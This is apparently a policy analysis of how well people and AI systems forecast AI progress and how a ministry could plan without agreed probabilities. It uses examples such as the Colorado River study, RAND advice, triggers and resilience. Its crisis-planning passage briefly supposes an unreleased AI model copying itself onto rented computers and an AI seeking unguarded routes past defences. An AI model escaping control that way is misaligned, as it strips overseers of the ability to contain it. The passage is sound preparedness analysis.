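| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
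| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so one such surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster made a mistake. Four surprises together are harder to excuse. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have given all four a joint chance of

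0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000. The experts' figures would have given about 1 in 500. But the results were not independent, since the same general improvement in language models probably lay behind all of them. If so, their joint chance could have been as high as 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures. The table is therefore closer to evidence of one large mistake about AI than to evidence of four.

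Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. One reason may be that experts also expected faster change in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 600,000 from experts and 320,000 from superforecasters. A ministry that concluded from the AI questions that it should always trust whoever expects the fastest change would have done badly on these climate questions.

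Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The choice of questions helped the formulas, because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It seems to have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat the extended trend. This suggests that a ministry should draw the trend line before paying for a forecast, and ask the forecaster to explain any departure from it.

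The organisers also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, and found correlations that were all close to zero. The scores therefore give a minister no basis for choosing between the median AI expert's 3% chance of extinction from AI and the median superforecaster's 0.38%. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, the comparison could easily have missed a modest link, so Knight's doubt about whether good judgment carries over to a new field remains open. More questions close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

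### Forecasts for a single year

People who followed AI closely did much better over one year. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast a set of results for the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. According to Epoch AI, most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. The first five rows are tests of AI systems. Where a row has two starting figures, the second includes OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared around the time of the survey.

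| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
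| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The forecast for Cybench was the worst of the five, partly because some forecasters did not extend the existing trend. Many also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so would attract scrutiny.

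The revenue forecast was too low by almost a factor of two. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. These respondents were more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. They also overestimated the rise in public concern, which was very small.

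The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise for autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. The Brier score for these medians is

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

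slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. Three questions are too few to say much about the forecasters, but the third concerns almost the same ability that the fictional ministry fears. A model could get the high rating by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating one. Many respondents argued that the first would be hard. They appear to have been right about that, but the second was enough. If "soon" in the ministry's table had meant within that year, the 30% would still have led to Prepare, so the mistake would not have changed the policy.

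### The expert panel's first results

The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 their median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the public's was 50%. According to Todd, AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and made a similar mistake, forecasting 32% for the end of 2026. He forecast 23% for the same date on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. That was well above the panel's average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Some panellists expected faster progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% on the test's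 hard problems by 2030.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed that it would slow halfway back to the old trend. He also expected test scores to rise by equal steps, but they tend to grow exponentially at first. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in the first six months, it will reach 10% after two years if it rises by equal steps, but 32% if it keeps doubling.

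The panel's forecasts for time horizons may also have relied on an old trend. When the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining 255 days of the year implies one doubling every 216 days, close to the historical 210 days in Greenblatt's estimate. At the 135 days he estimated for 2025, the horizon would reach about 5.6 hours. Todd had forecast six hours, which in October still seemed on track.

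### The Millennium Prize problems

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Several groups had forecast when AI would do something like this. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the views of the expert panel, and Todd gives his own forecast and the date from AI Impacts' 2024 survey. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports a forecast by leading human and AI forecasters, and Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) reports one by 17 of the site's users.

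| Forecaster | Asked in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | Median year about 2054 |
| Expert panel | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |
| Leading human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 |
| Metaculus users | October 2024 onwards | Median December 2035 |

The questions differ, so one event doesn't settle them all. The panel had to say whether AI would solve a problem or substantially help to solve one. The Metaculus question requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the date its users forecast may still turn out to be right. Some panellists seem to have read their question as stricter than it was. They thought 2027 and 2030 almost impossible because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years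 after publication, but the question was about a solution, not the prize.

An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so the median expert was not necessarily unreasonable. The result is more useful for comparing experts with each other. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 50% by 2030, for a Brier score of 0.25 or better. The least optimistic quarter gave 10% or less, for a score of 0.81 or worse. Suppose a minister had trusted two experts equally, one who said 50% and one who said 10%. The minister's trust in the first should now be

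0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10) = 83%.

This is a large change for one question, and it applies only to their views on AI and mathematics.

The panellists' reasons show what misled them. Many of those who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That rate suggests roughly a one-in-five chance of another solution in the next five years, which matches the median expert's figure. Knight would have recognised this as counting similar cases, but the cases all involved mathematicians working without modern AI. The optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within about a year and a half. Another company solved that problem, Navier–Stokes, slightly later than he had predicted. The pessimists mostly ignored his statement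 or dismissed it as corporate talk. One panellist cited the president of the institute that offers the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

The 2024 survey's date is also strange because it is twelve years later than the same researchers' combined date for HLMI. This is another sign that they did not work out their HLMI dates from particular abilities, though it isn't strictly a contradiction, since no human had solved Navier–Stokes either.

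### *AI 2027* and Todd's comparison

*AI 2027* looked like the most extreme forecast when it appeared, but it has turned out to be one of the better ones. The AI Futures Project, which published it, estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something predicted for two years after publication would take 27 to 34 months. Revenue grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario's largest error was overestimating public attention to AI, which barely registered in one survey. It also had China's government combining the country's AI projects in 2026, but there is no sign of this.

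Todd's wider comparison, published in October 2026, covers superforecasters, AI experts, the public and the heads of AI companies. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. The company heads were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

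Todd and the group behind *AI 2027* are grading their own forecasts. Both have argued for years that advanced AI could arrive soon, so a finding that most people underestimated AI supports their views. They also decide which predictions to count and how to combine them, which is why the group's estimate of its own pace is a range. But Todd reports that both of his clear misses were much too slow, and anyone can check the test scores and revenue figures he uses. Forecasts from the tournament and the panel erred in the same direction, so his choice of examples is unlikely to explain the pattern.

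### Forecasts that were too fast

A different choice of predictions gives a different picture. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website without named authors, tracks eleven prominent predictions. Five had closed by September 2026, and only one of those had come true, a prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The site counts these as misses:

- The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years.
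- A prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- A prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The site focuses on the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most. Some of its verdicts are also debatable. Altman, for example, wrote only that the predicted event may happen, so no outcome could have proved him wrong.

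Driverless cars are probably the best-known example of a technology that arrived late. In 2019 Musk said more than a million driverless Teslas would be working as taxis in 2020, but none were. The median expert on the panel expects driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one participant expects less than 7% by 2027. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because even after the cars work, companies have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another.

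AI's effects on the whole economy have also been small so far. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in output or employment by now. The panel's 2025 paper cites several studies that found small effects on total employment, though one of its sources suggests that AI may have reduced hiring for entry-level jobs in the most exposed occupations. It also cites the economist Jason Furman's view that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of recent US growth. This growth comes from spending on equipment and software rather than from AI making workers more productive.

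These results are consistent with the finding that most people underestimated AI. They underestimated what AI systems can do, and underestimated AI companies' revenue even more. Use at work was a little ahead of expectations: most panellists thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. A labour ministry that had expected little disruption would have been right so far, while a ministry responsible for cybersecurity would have been badly surprised. But a prediction that the economy won't change much is easy to get right in most years, and getting it right is little evidence of whether the same forecasters would notice a change coming.

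### Correcting for known errors

If a forecaster's errors usually go in the same direction, a ministry can correct for them. Todd's comparison suggests multiplying the waiting times that company heads announce by between one and three, and shortening those in the panel's forecasts of test scores. But the right correction varies widely. AI systems reached the panel's median FrontierMath forecast for 2030 in about one year instead of five, while the AI Digest's one-year forecast for the same test needed no correction.

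A ministry could also correct for an error that the forecaster has already fixed. Todd says he had stopped making his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. A ministry that moved one of his later forecasts even earlier because of his old record would probably overshoot.

Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarizes Stanford's latest five-yearly report on AI as saying that few people predicted where AI would be today, and that the next five years should surprise us just as much if the pace continues. The particular things AI does may surprise us that much. But a rational forecaster can't predict the direction of their next revision, so anyone who expects overall progress to be faster than they forecast should already be forecasting earlier dates.

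Alexander reports that some experts don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI. One argument for their view is that AI results tend to rise together, so a single period of unexpectedly fast progress can produce dozens of misses. The errors since 2022 may therefore reflect only one or two independent surprises. If progress slowed, many forecast dates would turn out to be too early at once, and a ministry that had learned to always move dates earlier would make the error worse.

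Nobody has scored a probability forecast for AGI against its arrival, so nobody knows how to correct one. Errors in forecasting AI's test results are evidence about AGI forecasts only if tests are a good guide to AGI, and forecasters disagree about whether they are. Epoch AI notes that Ege Erdil's timelines are longer than Eli Lifland's largely because Erdil thinks tests are a poorer measure of progress towards HLMI. Erdil could therefore accept every result in this record and keep his median of 2040. A minister who knows that experts' forecasts for FrontierMath were four years too late has some reason to expect AGI earlier than experts predict, but can't just subtract four years from their dates.

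### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters, and people also disagreed about when that would happen. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Cowen's estimate now looks much more accurate.

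In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. Some of the test's questions concern data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024. It adds that they mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers, although superforecasters do best in teams that revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that comparisons with the 2024 answers become less reliable over time.

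A second objection is that an AI system can do well by copying the market price. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line* (Dominus 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price. This weakens the claim that AI adds insight of its own on such questions, but the superforecasters' median did not reliably beat the price either.

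AI systems also score close to humans in contests that collect new human forecasts. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead shrank from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in the summer of 2026, a gap that luck could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in Metaculus's open contest that ended in September 2026.

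The main attraction of AI forecasts for a ministry is their low cost. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. An official could request forecasts on hundreds of possible developments and update them every month. But the September contest covered only four months, and nobody has rigorously tested AI systems on questions several years ahead. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year.

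Ministers need conditional forecasts most, since they want to know what will happen if they pass a law and if they don't. In about 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and that they expected it to improve gradually.

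Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a minister, because laws and accidents can have a common cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is entering a dangerous period, and that a safety law reduces the risk of a serious accident by a fifth whether or not the period is dangerous. Governments are much more likely to pass the law when they see danger.

| Period | Chance of the period | Chance that the law passes | Accident risk with the law | Accident risk without it |
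|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Calm | 70% | 10% | 4% | 5% |

The chance of an accident if the law passes is

(0.3 × 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.04) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

The same calculation gives about 9% if the law doesn't pass. Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who compared them would think the law more than triples the risk, when it actually reduces it.

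The remedy is to compare the two outcomes within each period. Real cases involve many such background conditions, and ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to forecast. An AI system could forecast each one at a modest cost. Alexander knows of at least one company that does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the idea with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. A government can't replay a year with and without a law, so nobody can check forecasts of the law's effects in this way.

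## Planning without agreed probabilities

When a ministry's advisers can't agree on a forecast, it can examine how each policy would turn out under each forecast. Planners in defence, flood control and water supply have worked this way for about two decades. The usual approach, which they call "predict then act", is to agree on how likely each future is and then choose the policy that suits those odds. The alternative is to start with the policies and look for futures in which each would fail. People then need to argue about the odds only where they would change the choice of policy.

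### Robust decision making

The best-known method of this kind is robust decision making. Lempert, Popper and Bankes described it in the RAND study that also defined deep uncertainty. In outline, the planners:

1. List the policies, the goals and the uncertain quantities, and build a model that connects them.
2. Run each policy through many futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities.
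3. Find out what the futures in which a policy fails have in common.
4. Revise the most promising policies to cope with those futures, and test them again.
5. Fix triggers, so that later measures come into force only if the world moves towards a future that needs them.

The model only has to show what would follow if a given set of assumptions were true, not predict what will happen, and a computer can work through thousands of sets.

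A policy is robust if it does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. One common test is whether its regret stays below some limit. In the fictional ministry's table, Wait has a loss of 100 if the dangerous ability arrives soon and 0 if it doesn't. The corresponding losses are 50 and 5 for Prepare, and 30 and 40 for Restrict. Suppose the chance of early arrival, p, could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the ministry will accept an expected loss up to 10 higher than that of the best policy for the true p.

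| Policy | Values of p for which it is acceptable | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 to 27% | 27% |
| Prepare | 0 to 82% | 82% |
| Restrict | 45% to 100% | 55% |

Prepare is the most robust of the three options, failing only when early arrival is very likely. Minimax regret also favours Prepare, but its result depends only on the largest regret. This test is less sensitive to a single extreme case because it measures how much of the range is acceptable. The ministry would next address Prepare's weakness, perhaps by drafting a restriction now and bringing it into force only if tests show that the ability is close.

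### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. In 2010 the seven states that share the river and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that helps them manage it, began a study of the next fifty years. Nobody knew how much water a warmer climate would leave in the river, so the planners combined many possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules. This gave 23,508 futures, and for each one they simulated the river month by month to 2060.

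One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, at least 1,000 feet above sea level. Under existing management, the goal was at risk when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Such conditions already appeared in the historical record, so people who disagreed about climate forecasts could still agree that the system had a weakness.

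The planners then tested four packages of measures. In the simulations, a manager started the next measure on the list whenever the levels of the two main reservoirs and the flow over the last five years fell below set limits. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, report that saving water in cities and on farms and desalinating groundwater were consistently effective. Ocean desalination and other options might be needed in futures that require more investment. Where supply declined, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost $4.75–5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. The states went ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret.

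Bloom later varied the triggers and found that acting at the first signs of shortage led to fewer failures but higher costs. Some strategies still led to too little spending in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. He also found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was above roughly 30%, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the region would need larger changes such as water markets. The states therefore still had to make a judgment about probability, but an easier one, because they only had to decide whether the chance was above or below roughly 30%.

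The basin's drought, still under way in 2022, had been unexpectedly long and severe, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). The Bureau still uses methods of this kind. For the rules that will apply after 2026, it is testing 400 sequences of river flow drawn from four forecasting methods. The aim is to find the conditions that lead to bad results rather than to predict the future, according to Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025). Nobody can say how the river would have fared under ordinary planning, so the case for the method depends more on its reasoning than on its results.

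The river planners could also simulate reservoirs whose behaviour engineers understand well. An AI ministry would have no comparable model of how a new AI ability leads to harm, or of how much a law would reduce that harm. Running a poor model 23,508 times doesn't improve it, although it can show which of its assumptions matter.

### RAND's advice on AGI

Sarma and colleagues apply the same thinking to AGI without a simulation. They compare AGI forecasts to the scenarios used by defence planners, who prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They argue that some policies are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through methods quite unlike today's. In each case, a government will need technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums for working with other countries. Other policies are based on an assumption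 about the date, which is early for strict safety rules in the near term and late for a wait-and-see policy on jobs. Officials who choose such a policy should state the assumption and say when they will review it.

When to act also depends on the problem. Sarma and colleagues want the timing of security measures to depend on demonstrated abilities, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. For these measures they advise assuming the earlier of the plausible dates. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments have to set up unemployment insurance and retraining schemes in advance, since this takes years. Support for research, training and computing infrastructure should continue regardless of the forecasts.

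This last recommendation is less neutral than it looks, because whether a policy is worthwhile in every scenario depends on what people fear and value as well as on when advanced AI arrives. Lifland and colleagues, who want the industry to pause, would say that speeding up AI research makes the scenarios where advanced AI arrives early more dangerous.

The report also gives mixed advice about triggers. Its summary recommends concrete ones, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. A later chapter warns against treating such signs as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one of them changed policy much. The two passages are consistent if a trigger only starts a review. But officials would then have to argue about the response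 when they have the least time to do so.

Language models did the primary drafting of the report, and Sarma and colleagues directed, checked and revised it, so its figures are worth checking at their source before use. Some are also out of date. For example, its table of indicators puts AI well below experts on the FrontierMath test, but AI had reached 94% on that test by September 2026.

*Radical Optionality* gives similar advice. It assumes that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that governments will have to oversee it anyway. It concludes that governments should build oversight institutions now and keep their options open.

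### Capability-based planning

From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic topped Britain's official register of risks. The country's preparations didn't allow for a disease that spreads before symptoms appear, so they were of little use against COVID-19. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, cite this as a warning against preparing for the most likely disaster. They propose that governments ask what they would need to be able to do in a wide range of AI crises. For example, officials can work out today who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge, and what law would let it shut the computers down, even if they have no idea how likely this is.

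The method starts with four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, the researchers chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations, which gave 28 scenarios in all. They also listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action and a target, such as containing AI systems already in use. For each capability and scenario, a rater asks whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and side effects.

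The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and team members rated each one at most twice. They judged that governments would have to prepare almost all of the 13 in advance. The abilities to mobilise institutions quickly and to act jointly with other countries ranked highest under most decision rules. If a full study confirmed this, ministers could start work on both before deciding how cautious to be.

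One rule, which counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, gave a different answer. Under it, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of the scenarios and containing AI systems in use qualified in 32%. The most widely useful capability is therefore not always the one that matters most in a crisis. Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all of them would work only 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of the time. A government that built only half the capabilities might be little safer than one that built none.

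Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the specific ranking as tentative, which is right with so few ratings. They also leave out triggers, so a ministry can use the method to decide what to build but not when to pay for the more expensive items.

### Probabilities hidden in the choice of scenarios

A planner who gives every scenario equal weight is still assigning probabilities implicitly. In the 2000s the US government based a list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. Counting each scenario once gave terrorism 80% of the weight, and the list favoured the capabilities needed against it. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the mix of scenarios in their own collection also acts as a set of weights, while adding explicit weights would bring back the forecasts they want to avoid. They try to make the bias visible by announcing the features in advance. But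 when several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, they chose the most severe one, so their collection leans towards disasters.

In the ministry's table, the range of p that analysts test affects which policy most often has the lowest expected loss. If they test every value from 0 to 100%, Prepare is best for 55% of the values and Restrict for 36%. If they test only values above 50%, Restrict is best for 73%. Choosing the range has the same effect as assigning probabilities to the values of p, even though nobody has stated any.

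The objection applies most strongly to results that come from counting futures, and less to findings about the conditions under which a policy fails. The river planners found that Lake Mead was in danger when flow fell below certain levels, and that finding would hold however many wet futures someone added. A ministry should therefore trust a statement such as "Prepare fails when early arrival is almost certain" more than a statement that Prepare succeeds in 82% of futures.

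### What a trigger is worth

Suppose the ministry puts p at 20% and chooses Prepare, which has an expected loss of 14. It considers adding a trigger that would also bring the restriction into force if AI passes a certain test. Preparation still adds 5 to the loss from the restriction, so the loss after an alarm is 35 if the ability arrives soon and 45 if it doesn't. Without the trigger, the losses would be 50 and 5. A true alarm therefore reduces the loss by 15, and a false one increases it by 40.

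If the ability is going to arrive soon, the warning comes in time half the time. The expected saving is

0.2 × 0.5 × 15 = 1.5.

Let f be the chance of a false alarm if the ability isn't going to arrive soon. The expected cost is

0.8 × f × 40 = 32f.

The trigger is worth using only if f is below 1.5 / 32, or about 4.7%. This threshold is demanding and depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Highest false-alarm rate at which the trigger pays |
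|---|---|
| As above | 4.7% |
| The warning comes in time only 10% of the time | 0.9% |
| p is 50% | 19% |
| A false alarm costs only 10 | 19% |

The ministry has the most control over the last of these. If it can recognise a false alarm and lift the restriction quickly, it can use a much more sensitive trigger.

Triggers don't remove the need for probabilities. With the original losses, acting on an alarm makes sense only if the ministry is then at least 73% sure that the ability will arrive soon, because 15 × 0.73 is about equal to 40 × 0.27. The ministry has to judge how often the test result would come before the ability and how often it would appear without the ability following. Evidence about AI tests is more directly relevant to these rates than to when AI will become dangerous, but nobody has a record of past alarms from which to calculate them.

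The ministry could also do nothing until an alarm and only then prepare. Even if there were no false alarms, and late preparation worked as well as early preparation, the expected loss would be

0.2 × (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100) = 15,

which is slightly worse than the 14 from preparing at once. On these figures, the ministry should start the cheap measures now and keep triggers for the expensive ones, much as Sarma and colleagues advise.

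New information may settle questions of fact over time, but Nordström doesn't expect it to settle uncertainty about what is possible or what people value. A trigger tied to a test for biological weapons won't activate if the danger turns out to be something nobody thought to test for.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on resilience, which means acting in advance so that society can limit the damage when harm occurs. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the disagreement between people who expect superintelligence and people who expect AI to be a normal technology is unlikely to go away. They also argue that compromise won't help much, because a measure against one danger can make another worse. They therefore look for policies that would be useful, or at least harmless, if their own view of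 AI proved wrong.

They put these policies into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. The second builds knowledge and expertise, for example by hiring technical staff in government. The third includes early-warning systems, defences against known dangers and legal protection for whistleblowers. They expect these three groups to help however AI develops. The fourth promotes competition and open models, which they concede might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded, so this group meets their own standard of robustness less well than the others.

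Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Governments could fund research into how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report accidents, and tell researchers what sort of evidence would change policy. When comparing other policies, they could count what they would learn from each as a benefit. In the ministry's table, if the ministry could find out for certain whether the ability will arrive soon, it would choose Restrict if so and Wait if not, reducing its expected loss from 14 to 0.2 × 30 = 6. Perfect information would therefore be worth 8, more than the loss of 5 from Prepare if the ability doesn't arrive soon. Real research would be worth less, but it could still be well worth funding.

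Their May 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by how much it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They ask for stronger justification the more extraordinary the intervention is.

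Kapoor and Narayanan rely heavily on history. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Programs that find software flaws far faster than people can have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked better, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no such physical bottleneck. These cases show that governments can exaggerate the danger of a new tool. They are weaker evidence about a technology that might act on its own, which encryption never could. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a while on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major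 websites, and that limiting access to the most advanced AI may help in the short run.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments have done little to build resilience because it needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This difficulty also weakens their case for resilience, because a minister has to compare restriction with the resilience that the government is likely to build, which may be much less than the essay describes.

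In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central". They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so determine the pace of change. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it for early warning. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is improving much faster on tasks whose answers are easy to check than on open-ended tasks like writing papers.

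Part of the choice for a ministry is which test to use as a trigger. A test of open-ended research should give fewer false alarms than a coding test, but it may warn too late. METR's report of the same month suggests that AI had sped up AI research a good deal before it could write an acceptable paper.

### Harm that is fast or permanent

People who expect much faster progress doubt that resilience will be enough. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be able to do things Narayanan and Kapoor assume are impossible. It also argues that society should prepare for dangers that are not yet immediate.

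Resilience works by absorbing a shock, learning from it and repairing the damage. This takes time and requires enough survivors to do the repairs. Screening orders for synthetic DNA may stop a terrorist who follows a known recipe, but an AI far more capable than its opponents could look for an unguarded route. Slow institutions are also a problem, because defenders usually have to wait for an organisation to change. Kapoor and Narayanan's May essay notes that attackers, unlike companies adopting AI, don't face this delay.

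The speed of the harm matters most if the harm is permanent. If the losses from early arrival are ten times larger, as before, and p stays at 20%, preparing has an expected loss of 104 and immediate restriction has one of 92. A trigger can still do better than either. Preparing now and restricting after an alarm has an expected loss of 84.5 if the warning has a 50% chance of coming in time and there are no false alarms. If that chance is below about 31%, restricting at once is better, even with no false alarms.

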